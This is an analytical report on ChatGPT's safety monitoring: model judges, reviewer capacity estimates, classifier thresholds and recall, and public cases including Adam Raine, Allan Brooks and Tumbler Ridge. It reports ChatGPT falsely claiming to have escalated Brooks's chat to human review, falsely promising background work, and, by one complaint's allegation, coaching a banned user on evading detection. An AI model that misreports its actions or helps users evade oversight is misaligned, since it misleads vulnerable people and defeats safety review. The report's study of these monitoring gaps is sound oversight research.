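The experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024, and neither task involved a person in distress. But the conditions that caused the problem also exist in safety work. Raters often have little time, as with GlobalLogic's ten-minute tasks, and they cannot see whether a comforting answer helped anyone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in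 how they judge. A company can reduce this risk by using fresh raters, giving them more time and including items whose answers it can verify.

### Models as judges

Companies increasingly use a model to grade another model's answers. Bentley and colleagues gave four models the same form and 90 conversations as the clinicians. The models' chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict ranged from 0.77 to 0.82.

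That does not make the models better judges than the clinicians, who scored 0.77 with one another, because a majority verdict has fewer random errors than an individual's and is easier to agree with. When the researchers added GPT-4o as another rater alongside the clinicians, overall agreement was almost unchanged, at 0.76, so on this task, with this form, the model was about as reliable as another clinician.

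The overall score also doesn't show how often the models missed serious harm. The four models recognised only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that most of the clinicians considered highly harmful, so they missed roughly one case in five. For a company deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release, those misses are more serious than an equal number of false alarms.

Models are much more consistent than people, at least with themselves. When each of the four models judged the same conversations five times, its agreement between runs was at least 0.92. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) shows the scale this makes possible. A small OpenAI model judged 30,660 replies to people in crisis three times each, and its scores barely changed between runs. It classed between 0.3% and 2.8% of replies as harmful, depending on which chatbot had written them. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the judge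 was grading some of its own replies, which Bentley and colleagues advise against in case a model scores its own work too generously.

Automated judging saves a lot of labour. The DICES raters typically took two minutes per conversation. At that speed, people would have needed more than 3,000 hours to make the 91,980 judgements in *Between Help and Harm*, at a cost of over $150,000 at Project Lily's $50 an hour. Clinicians would probably have cost more. Adler's essay puts the computing cost of an automated check for sycophancy at less than $10.

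Using several models as judges does not necessarily work better than using one. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared a single judge with a jury of models on replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and the single judge did slightly better. Extra judges are useful only if they make different mistakes. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the models were compared with human raters who had less expertise. The researchers planned to use specialist raters in later work.

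### Faults that users had not noticed

OpenAI has also used models to search for problems that nobody had thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges examined millions of past conversations in several languages, from users whose settings allowed it. The judges first looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. They then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused this, quoted the evidence and scored the fault's severity from 0 to 7. Finally, they grouped similar faults.

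Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it warned against asking for money, then later polished a message asking someone for a gift card. Some users complained openly, but the judges also found faults that users did not seem to have noticed.

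People check the model judges on a sample. OpenAI built a test set of harmless and faulty behaviour from real conversations and red teaming, and human experts labelled it. Newer judge models matched the experts' severity ratings more closely, found more of the real faults and raised fewer false alarms. The judges' findings also matched differences between ChatGPT versions that OpenAI already knew about. These checks are sensible, but experts can disagree about labels just as other labellers do, and no team could read millions of verdicts one by one.

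A search that starts from a worsening mood is especially weak at finding harmful flattery. A user whose delusion ChatGPT encourages may become happier as the conversation goes on, so the search could miss some of the most dangerous conversations. OpenAI would need other starting points to find them, such as a random sample or signs of an increasingly implausible belief.

### Cases that nobody sampled

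In all of these experiments, someone chose the items. Planting conversations with known verdicts in reviewers' queues fairly tests how reviewers handle those kinds of conversation, but it reveals little about the kinds that nobody thought to include.

A chatbot can pass a large test and still fail many people. If it answers a random sample of 1,000 users in crisis and every answer is good, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (dividing three by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit with 95% confidence). Among the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be up to 3,600 people. Real tests rarely use a random sample. They use difficult prompts or simulated users, and Bentley and colleagues' clinicians found the simulated users' writing style only somewhat realistic. Many of those users were also either more or less open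 about their feelings than the researchers intended, which matters because people who only hint at suicide are the hardest to recognise.

Missed cases are even harder to count. In the hypothetical example from the first section, the classifier missed 30 real cases among the 98,800 conversations it did not flag, or about one in 3,300. A reviewer reading unflagged conversations at random, at two minutes each, would need about 110 hours on average to find one. A second model could narrow the search by picking out some of the cases the classifier missed. But if both models learned from raters who overlooked the same kind of hint, both would tend to miss it too, and the company would need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations to discover the problem.

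## Disclosed numbers and a capacity calculation: how few reviewers there are

Somebody needs time to read each conversation that software flags. OpenAI's main public documents do not state how many reviewers the company has, but they contain job descriptions and a few measures of workload. Together with the number of ChatGPT users, these are enough to estimate how much a team of a given size could read.

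### "Small" and "tiny"

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that "a small team" reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The investigation on the Pulitzer Center site describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

A company has some reason to make its safety team sound big, and investigative reporters have some reason to make it sound small, so it is some evidence of a small team that both chose words like "small" and "tiny". But we can't infer a headcount from these words, because a team of 15 is small by almost any standard and a team of 200 is tiny relative to a billion users.

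The work has also grown since August 2025. Trained reviewers now check alerts to parents and, since May 2026, possible warnings to a user's trusted contact. OpenAI brings in mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases involving violence.

OpenAI's advertisement for a safety response analyst offers $189,000 to $210,000 a year plus shares, and asks for at least five years' experience. The team covers urgent cases day and night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. OpenAI therefore probably has at least five such analysts, though the true number could be much higher. These analysts also deal with fraud, privacy complaints and regulators, so only part of their time goes to people in danger.

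Child protection figures give a better clue. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, between January and June 2026. OpenAI wrote in its European report for 2024 that a human moderator reviews images and videos that classifiers identify as possible child sexual abuse material, and that the company reports whatever the moderator finds illegal.

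If somebody still checks every report and each check takes five minutes, checking the six months of reports took about 10,500 hours. A reviewer who reads for 30 hours a week can do 780 hours in six months, so the reports would occupy about 14 people and leave them no time for conversations about suicide. The true number could be higher, because moderators also look at false alarms that never become reports. It could be lower if OpenAI automatically reports exact matches with known abuse images.

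The same page lists 28 emergency requests for user data that OpenAI received from governments, about one a week. The count covers only incoming requests, so it does not show how often OpenAI's reviewers contacted the police.

### What regulators have asked for

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on their moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions "human moderation resources" as one of the subjects of these reports but gives no staff numbers. The Act requires a count of moderators by language only from "very large online platforms", a status ChatGPT did not have in 2025.

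The letter is more useful for showing how the other figures can be misread. OpenAI reports the typical time it took to act on a complaint, but for a broad category such as the protection of minors, it calculates the median for each subcategory and then takes the median of those medians, regardless of how many complaints each subcategory contains. For example, a category might have one subcategory in which 10,000 complaints took a median of 20 hours, and two others with a handful of complaints each and medians of zero hours and one hour. The published figure for the whole category would be one hour, although at least 5,000 complaints took 20 hours or more.

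The counts of enforcement actions have a similar problem. OpenAI may take several actions over one piece of content, and it records warnings in the column for suspensions. Nobody can calculate from these totals how many conversations a person read.

The rules became stricter on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the search function now falls under duties that include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data. They expect many questions about the decision's reach to remain open until the Commission begins supervising. One question is how far the duties extend to a private conversation that involves no search.

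Even this status may not lead to a disclosed headcount, because Article 42(2) of the Act, which requires one, mentions very large platforms but not search engines. Auditors could still ask OpenAI how many people read flagged conversations, since the answer is directly relevant to whether its safeguards work.

Regulators can get such figures when they ask. In January 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner published the number of moderators at the social network X before and after Elon Musk bought it. In October 2025 the same office sent legal notices to AI companion companies asking how they protect children.

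### Users per reviewer

The number of users is much easier to find, and it has grown quickly. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. By the end of July it had more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Adam Fry, who heads OpenAI's consumer products, put the weekly figure at 1.2 billion on 2 November, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company repeated the figure at a press briefing around the start of December and added that more than 100 million of these users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

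Weekly users therefore rose by half in about a year. OpenAI may well have hired more reviewers, but it would have needed 50% more to keep the number of users per reviewer constant.

Social media companies offer a rough comparison. In their first reports under the Digital Services Act, in autumn 2023, TikTok declared about 6,100 moderators for the EU and X about 2,300. TikTok had roughly 135 million monthly users there, or 22,000 per moderator, and X had roughly 110 million, or 48,000 per moderator. At those ratios, a service with 1.2 billion users would have between 25,000 and 55,000 moderators.

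That range is not a sensible target for OpenAI. TikTok and X counted monthly users in one region, while OpenAI counts weekly users worldwide. Moderators at TikTok and X also deal with public posts, including spam and copied videos that hardly matter in a private chat.

European user numbers for ChatGPT do little to make the comparison more precise. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to the end of September 2026. This figure leaves out people who only chat, the users most relevant to reviewers' work.

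### How many people would it take?

Another approach is to calculate the staff needed from the amount of work. The number of cases comes from OpenAI's estimate, discussed in the section on experiments, that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company's documents do not give the number of conversations its software flags each week or the time a reviewer spends on each one, so both have to be assumed.

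The formula is:

reviewers = weekly users × share with signs × minutes per case ÷ 60 ÷ reading hours per week

Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for how long a reviewer needs to read a conversation, look at the user's earlier behaviour and record a decision. Thirty hours of reading a week leaves time for breaks, training and meetings. At February's 900 million users, 0.15% is 1.35 million people. Reading one conversation from each would take 225,000 hours a week, or 7,500 reviewers. At 1.2 billion users, the same share is 1.8 million people, or about three new cases a second. Reviewing them would take 300,000 hours a week, or 10,000 reviewers.

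Each assumption could be wrong by a wide margin. The table starts from 10,000 reviewers and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| None: 1.2 billion users, 0.15%, 10 minutes, 30 hours | 10,000 |
| Two minutes per case | 2,000 |
| Thirty minutes per case | 30,000 |
| Twenty hours of reading a week, to protect reviewers' health | 15,000 |
| Two reviewers read every case | 20,000 |
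| The true share is twice OpenAI's estimate | 20,000 |
| Software correctly picks out the most urgent tenth | 1,000 |
| Possible psychosis, mania and emotional reliance added, ignoring overlaps | 24,700 |
| Software finds 80% of cases, and only 10% of its flags are real | 80,000 |

The largest figure, in the last row, comes from including ordinary false alarms. Every other row assumes that the software sends reviewers only real cases. The last row uses the classifier from the worked example at the start, which flags about 1.2% of conversations. Applied each week to one conversation from each of 1.2 billion users, it would flag 14.4 million conversations, nine-tenths of them harmless.

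The assumed reading time may also be too low. Two minutes might be enough for a short exchange with an obvious threat, but the neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak and his colleagues, who studied delusions associated with chatbots, found that some of the most dangerous conversations are very long. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published by the Observer, reports that users typically begin with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot and only then enter a loop in which it confirms their beliefs. Reading such a conversation from the beginning could take a reviewer far more than ten minutes.

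The 0.15% figure is also uncertain. It leaves out people whom the detection process missed or who showed no explicit signs, and it might include some who were never in danger. Members of OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing do not know how the company arrived at a related estimate, that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. One told the Observer that some things were "opaque".

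Cost helps to explain why nobody has hired large numbers of reviewers. At the bottom of the advertised salary range, 10,000 analysts would cost $1.9 billion a year before shares and benefits. The same number of people working 40 hours a week at the $50 an hour that Project Lily's raters earn would cost about $1 billion a year. Cox found that those raters judge answers and do not handle emergencies, so they cannot currently make up for the shortage of reviewers.

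OpenAI does not try to have a person read every conversation about suicide, and there are good reasons not to. Many of these users want to talk without a stranger reading along, and often the best response is a good answer from ChatGPT within seconds. The calculation is most useful for seeing what share of cases people could read:

| Hypothetical team | Weekly users per reviewer | Cases read per week | Share of 1.8 million cases |
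|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 million | 3,600 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 12 million | 18,000 | 1% |
| 500 | 2.4 million | 90,000 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 600,000 | 360,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 120,000 | 1.8 million | 100% |

Even a team of 2,000 reviewers, which few people would call small, would leave four in five cases to the software. If "small" and "tiny" are at all accurate descriptions, software alone handles the overwhelming majority of conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent.

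### A queue that falls behind

A shortage of reviewers causes delay as well as gaps. A team of 100 can read 18,000 conversations a week. If the software sends it 19,000, the team is about 5% short, and the backlog grows by 1,000 every week. After ten weeks the backlog is 10,000 conversations, and a new one waits almost four days if the team reads them in order. The wait keeps getting longer until the company hires more reviewers, flags fewer conversations or discards some of the backlog.

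The Pulitzer Center's headline about reading chats "too late to help" may refer to this delay, since a correct verdict that comes days later can't help someone who is deciding tonight whether to die.

OpenAI can reduce the danger by moving urgent cases to the front. It aims to review possible alerts to trusted contacts in under an hour, which is feasible if only a few arrive at once. But software has to pick out the urgent cases before anyone has read the conversation. A user who writes openly about pills goes to the front, while one who hints at suicide by writing that the cat will be better off with a neighbour may wait with the harmless cases. If the number of staff is fixed, reviewing priority cases faster also makes everyone else wait longer.

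If 100 reviewers each read for 30 hours a week, in shifts that cover day and night, an average of 18 are reading at any moment, across all countries and languages. If only two of the reviewers read Portuguese, a Brazilian user may wait much longer for a review than that average suggests.

### When the danger is one in a million

Signs of suicidal intent are more common than signs of some other dangers, such as a user seriously preparing a mass shooting. For a danger that affects one user in a million each week, a classifier would be impressive if it caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else.

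At 900 million users, there would be 900 real cases. The classifier would find 810 of them and raise about 900,000 false alarms. At 1.2 billion users, it would find 1,080 of 1,200 real cases and raise 1.2 million false alarms. With either number of users, about one flag in 1,100 would be real.

Reading all those flags at ten minutes each would take about 6,700 people. Each would read 180 conversations a week and see a real case about once every six weeks. It is hard to stay alert under those conditions, and a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

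The company can change this balance by moving the flagging threshold. The recall and false alarm rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Real cases found | Real cases missed | False alarms | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 40% | 0.001% | 480 | 720 | 12,000 | 70 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 840 | 360 | 120,000 | 670 |
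| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 1,080 | 120 | 1.2 million | 6,700 |
| Low | 97% | 1% | 1,164 | 36 | 12 million | 66,700 |

A company with 70 reviewers could read everything in its queue on time by choosing the very high threshold, but the software would then miss 60% of the people it was meant to find.

Lowering the threshold from very high to high finds another 360 people and takes about 50 hours of reading for each person found. The next step finds another 240, at 750 hours each, and the last finds 84 more, at more than 21,000 hours each. At $50 an hour, finding one more person costs $2,500 in the first step, $37,500 in the next and over $1 million in the last.

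Finding someone may not prevent a death, because the reviewer may misjudge the case or the police may arrive too late. Even so, $2,500 to find a person preparing a massacre seems cheap, and $37,500 is easy to defend. If the real figures were anything like these, a company that stopped at 70 reviewers could not plausibly blame the mathematics for its decision. The argument is weaker at the low threshold, where the money would probably do more good elsewhere and reviewers would read 12 million harmless private conversations a week.

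Privacy counts against the cheaper steps too. Lowering the threshold from very high to high would let strangers read the chats of another 108,000 innocent users a week. Some of these users would be novelists, worried parents or people making tasteless jokes, and a few might be banned or visited by the police because a reviewer misunderstood them.

### Adding a second filter

A company could have a larger, slower model read the 1.2 million conversations flagged at the medium threshold before passing any to human reviewers. If this model kept 90% of the real cases and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, reviewers would receive about 13,000 conversations, of which 972 would be real cases. Around 72 people could read them all.

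This arrangement would find about twice as many people as the very high threshold (972 against 480) with almost the same staff. It is the best argument against the claim that OpenAI must hire thousands of reviewers, and it probably resembles what the company does. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated in May 2026, lists its detection tools, which include classifiers and reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering). The page also says that staff "may review" flagged content, so there may be flags that no person ever reads.

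However, the second model receives only what the classifier flagged, so it cannot recover any of the 120 people already missed, and it misses another 108. It may also miss the same kinds of cases as the classifier if both were trained on the same labels.

OpenAI's published accuracy figures do not show where its software would fall in the table. In its report for 2024, the company reported a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall across many thresholds. A larger area means better performance overall, but a 42% improvement could be a rise from 0.20 to 0.28 or from 0.60 to 0.85, and the figure does not show which threshold the company uses.

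Tests also overstate a classifier's precision when they contain a much larger share of harmful messages than real traffic does. On a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate would correctly flag 900 messages and wrongly flag one, for a precision of 99.9%. Its precision is 0.09% when one message in a million is harmful.

### Reading at random

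A company could ask people to read randomly chosen conversations instead of relying on flags. This avoids the classifier's blind spots and works well for common faults.

Random sampling fails for rare faults. If a fault occurs once in every million conversations, the probability that a random conversation does not contain it is 0.999999, and the probability that none of *n* conversations contains it is 0.999999 to the power *n*. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that second probability must fall to 5%, which takes about 3 million conversations. The previous section's shortcut, three divided by the rate, gives the same number.

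| How often the fault occurs | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| Once in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| Once in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |
| Once in a million | 3 million | 500,000 hours |

The sample in the last row would take about 320 reviewers a year to read. A 50% chance of catching the fault requires only about 690,000 conversations, while a 99% chance requires 4.6 million. Reading each conversation for two minutes instead of ten saves four-fifths of the time, but a hurried reader may miss the fault. If reviewers notice it only 70% of the time, they need to read 4.3 million conversations to keep the chance of catching it at 95%.

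Even if each of the 1.2 billion weekly users had only one conversation a week, a fault this rare would occur 1,200 times.

One example is also too few to measure a trend, because a sample expected to contain one case could easily contain none or three. To estimate the rate to within about 20% either way, the company would need around 100 cases, and so around 100 million conversations. People cannot read that many, but a model can. When OpenAI had AI judges examine millions of past conversations, as the previous section described, the sample was large enough for one-in-a-million faults to begin to appear. Human readers could then check the few hundred conversations that the judges considered worst, which is a much better use of a small team than reading at random.

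### The people missing from the queue

Reviewers see only the cases the software flags, so their work can measure its precision but not its recall.

The table shows two situations that would look the same to every reviewer.

| | Software that finds most cases | Software that misses most cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in the queue | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| False alarms in the queue | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
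| Precision | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Real cases outside the queue | 120 | 9,720 |
| Recall | 90% | 10% |

More reviewers, better training or longer shifts would not help anyone tell the two columns apart. A fall in the number of real cases in the queue would not help either, because it could mean that fewer people are in danger or that users have started to phrase things in ways the software does not detect.

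*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, an article in the Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material at a time when the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. The searches it did run had close to zero recall for distress, and a reviewer working through the fraud queue would have had no reason to suspect that these conversations were being missed.

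A company can look for missed cases by sampling unflagged conversations. If it had missed 9,720 cases among 1.2 billion users, it would need to read about 370,000 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding one, or about 30 million if it had missed only 120. A company that read 370,000 and found nothing could be fairly confident that its recall was above 10%, but it would still be far from showing that its recall was 90%.

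Reviewers could find missed cases with less reading by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold, where such cases are probably more common. OpenAI could use the results to decide whether to lower the threshold slightly. But this method would not find people whose messages scored close to zero, such as someone who discusses a plan entirely as the plot of a game.

The most promising method uses reports from families, hospitals, the police and other users, who sometimes tell the company about a conversation that ended badly or nearly did. For each report, the company can check whether its software had already flagged the conversation. If it had flagged 20 of 50 such conversations, estimated recall would be 40%, with a margin of error from about 28% to 54%. Ecologists use the same principle to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them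 and count how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

The estimate is reliable only if the second catch, the reported cases, is representative of all cases. Reported cases are likely to be more severe than unreported ones, and severe cases may be easier for software to detect. If so, the true recall would be lower than 40%. People who live alone are also less likely to have a relative who finds the chat and reports it. The figure would still be far more informative than the size of the queue or the number of bans. A handful of staff could produce it in a few days, because OpenAI already has both the reports and the record of what its software flagged.

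## Case reports and outside tests: what live review caught and missed

A few of the conversations that ended badly have become public, mostly because families sued or employees talked to reporters. For each one, it is useful to know what the user wrote, whether software flagged it, whether a person read it, what that person decided and what happened next. Many of these details come from court complaints, in which lawyers select the facts that help their clients, or from OpenAI, which is defending itself.

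### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. He began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. According to a New York Times investigation that the Khaleej Times republished, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and its final messages included practical instructions.

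His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to their complaint, the company's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The parents allege that OpenAI still never ended a conversation, contacted them or brought in a person.

The numbers come only from the complaint, but the lack of a human reader fits what is known about OpenAI's procedures. In early 2025 its investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and the human review that OpenAI described in August 2025 was for users who planned to harm others. A high self-harm score could block an answer, though the company acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious content was and let through answers they should have blocked. The flags in the complaint therefore seem to have been scores that software recorded but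 no reviewer was assigned to read.

A reviewer could have read the 23 highest-scoring messages in a few minutes. Finding them among other users' messages would have been harder, but OpenAI already had an automated system that counted each account's rule violations. A similar count of self-harm flags would probably have put an account with 377 flags near the front of a review queue.

The family also claims that OpenAI intentionally weakened its self-harm safeguards before Raine's death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. If so, the lack of a human reviewer may be the smaller part of the failure, since stronger safeguards might have prevented the worst answers.

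### Allan Brooks

In 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent more than 300 hours over about three weeks in one conversation with ChatGPT. It convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks began to doubt this and tried to report the chatbot.

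ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI immediately, and later falsely claimed to have marked the chat "for human review as a high-severity incident". Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT claimed that the conversation had set off a flag automatically and that it had also triggered one manually. The chatbot can neither start a human review nor see the system that flags conversations.

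Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the whole exchange. Despite four years at the company, he found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability, which it had not. A user without his background is unlikely to realise the claims are false, and someone who believes a safety team is already reading may stop looking for help elsewhere.

Brooks wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the chat. Adler found that the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalisation settings, and that support did not pass the case to the trust and safety team. Brooks finally broke free of the delusion with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

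Adler also tested whether software could have noticed the problem. He ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a sample of 200 messages from the conversation. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside rates from ordinary chats, because a chatbot helping with a spreadsheet also agrees with most of what the user writes. Telling someone he is uniquely gifted is more unusual.

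Brooks had broken no rule and was not threatening anyone, so a classifier that looked for violations in his messages would have found little. The warning signs were in ChatGPT's answers. Adler complains that OpenAI had tools for detecting these signs but had not connected the tools to the rest of its safety work. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

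### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned her from ChatGPT, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at a nearby secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). Software detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

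The Wall Street Journal found that about a dozen employees debated the case and some saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, according to a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The leaders decided against it.

Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT after the ban. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company found her other account only after her name became public. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) describes an amended complaint filed on 8 December that quotes from her chats. According to the complaint, she told the chatbot why she had lost her earlier account, it coached her on avoiding detection, and the chats about mass murder continued for months.

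The main disputes are about how OpenAI made its decision and how the chatbot behaved.

| Question | The plaintiffs' allegations | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Should OpenAI have told the police in June 2025? | A team of threat specialists recommended it, and leaders rejected the recommendation twice | The account did not meet the threshold used at the time |
| Who decided? | Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled staff; some suits name policy chief Chris Lehane | Neither Altman nor Lehane was involved in the decision |
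| Why did it not tell them? | To protect the company's reputation and valuation | It denies this |
| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | It engaged with her violent fantasies for more than a year and gave advice on firearms | It declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 messages |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's denial about Lehane in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI's counts of refusals and offers of help come from a court motion of 6 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The court has not ruled on OpenAI's liability.

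Both sides could be right about the chatbot, which may have refused many requests and granted others. But the 1,800 refusals help OpenAI less than they may seem to. If many were responses to violent requests, the software had repeatedly detected a problem, and a rising count of refusals could be used to send an account back to a reviewer.

OpenAI also pointed out that more than 10,000 messages never mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. That is relevant to whether the company could have foreseen this particular attack, but less so to whether she was dangerous, since someone can plan a shooting without telling a chatbot where it will happen.

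Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the deaths. The police would have had eight months to act, and Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, according to the complaint. But they might have visited her and found nothing they could act on. Reviewers also did not know in June 2025 what she would later do. Judging their decision fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI banned that year belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

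### What followed the attack

OpenAI met British Columbia officials at a previously scheduled meeting the day after the shooting. According to Seekyoursounds, the province says the company did not mention its concerns about the shooter's chats and asked for a police contact only a day later. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI approached the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, as the force confirmed. The police also said they were reviewing the suspect's devices and online activity.

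Canadian ministers questioned OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the banned account today, it would refer the account to the police under its revised criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier. The letter gives no exact date, but some of this work seems to have happened before the attack. If the new criteria were already in use, OpenAI might have referred this account in time by rechecking those it had banned for violence in 2025. A company that changes its threshold should probably reopen its recent borderline cases, which would take far less work than searching every conversation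 again.

Altman apologised publicly in April for not alerting the police. Families and victims filed seven lawsuits that month, and 30 more plaintiffs joined in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia sued on 21 September. The province wants damages for costs such as a new school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). On 11 February 2027, a judge will hear OpenAI's request to dismiss the case.

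### What investigators do catch

Review has had clearer successes with organised abuse. OpenAI began publishing reports on malicious use in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks, including influence operations and scams.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a later case, in which someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The chatbot's training led it to refuse. But the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI's human investigators found evidence in these requests of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

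Child abuse material accounts for the largest published numbers. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026. This is not a count of offenders, because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image and also counts supplementary reports, as it explains in its report for early 2025.

These problems suit investigators for several reasons. People who run scams or propaganda campaigns repeat themselves, often across many accounts, so an investigator who finds one account can search for others like it. The operations also last for weeks or months, so a ban that comes weeks after the start still cuts them short. With child abuse material, hash-matching finds copies of known images without anyone having to interpret the images, although it cannot recognise new ones. The law on this material is also unusually clear. OpenAI's *Combating online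 child sexual exploitation* notes that possessing or creating it is illegal in the United States, even for companies that want to test their models' safeguards.

Reviewers have none of these advantages when a teenager is suicidal. The case may involve one account, one night and no forbidden image, and the reviewer has to guess at the teenager's state of mind.

Review can sometimes identify an individual threat too. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he described plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend, according to *OpenAI reports Florida man to FBI over ChatGPT murder threats*. He pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking and received eight years of probation. He had stated a plan against an identifiable victim, so his case probably met even a strict threshold. Van Rootselaar's chats in June 2025 were evidently harder to judge.

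### When OpenAI tells someone else

OpenAI's rules for contacting outsiders changed several times between August 2025 and late 2026. A dash means that the company announced no relevant change.

| Date | Danger to others | Danger to an adult user | Danger to a teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Company may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm | No police referral | Parental controls planned |
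| September 2025 | – | – | Linked parents may receive an alert after a human check; contact with the authorities becomes possible |
| By February 2026 | Referral no longer depends on the user mentioning a target, means and time; mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases | – | – |
| April–May 2026 | Company notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk | A contact the user has chosen may receive a notice after a human check | – |
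| August 2026 | – | – | Parent alerts extended to eating disorders |

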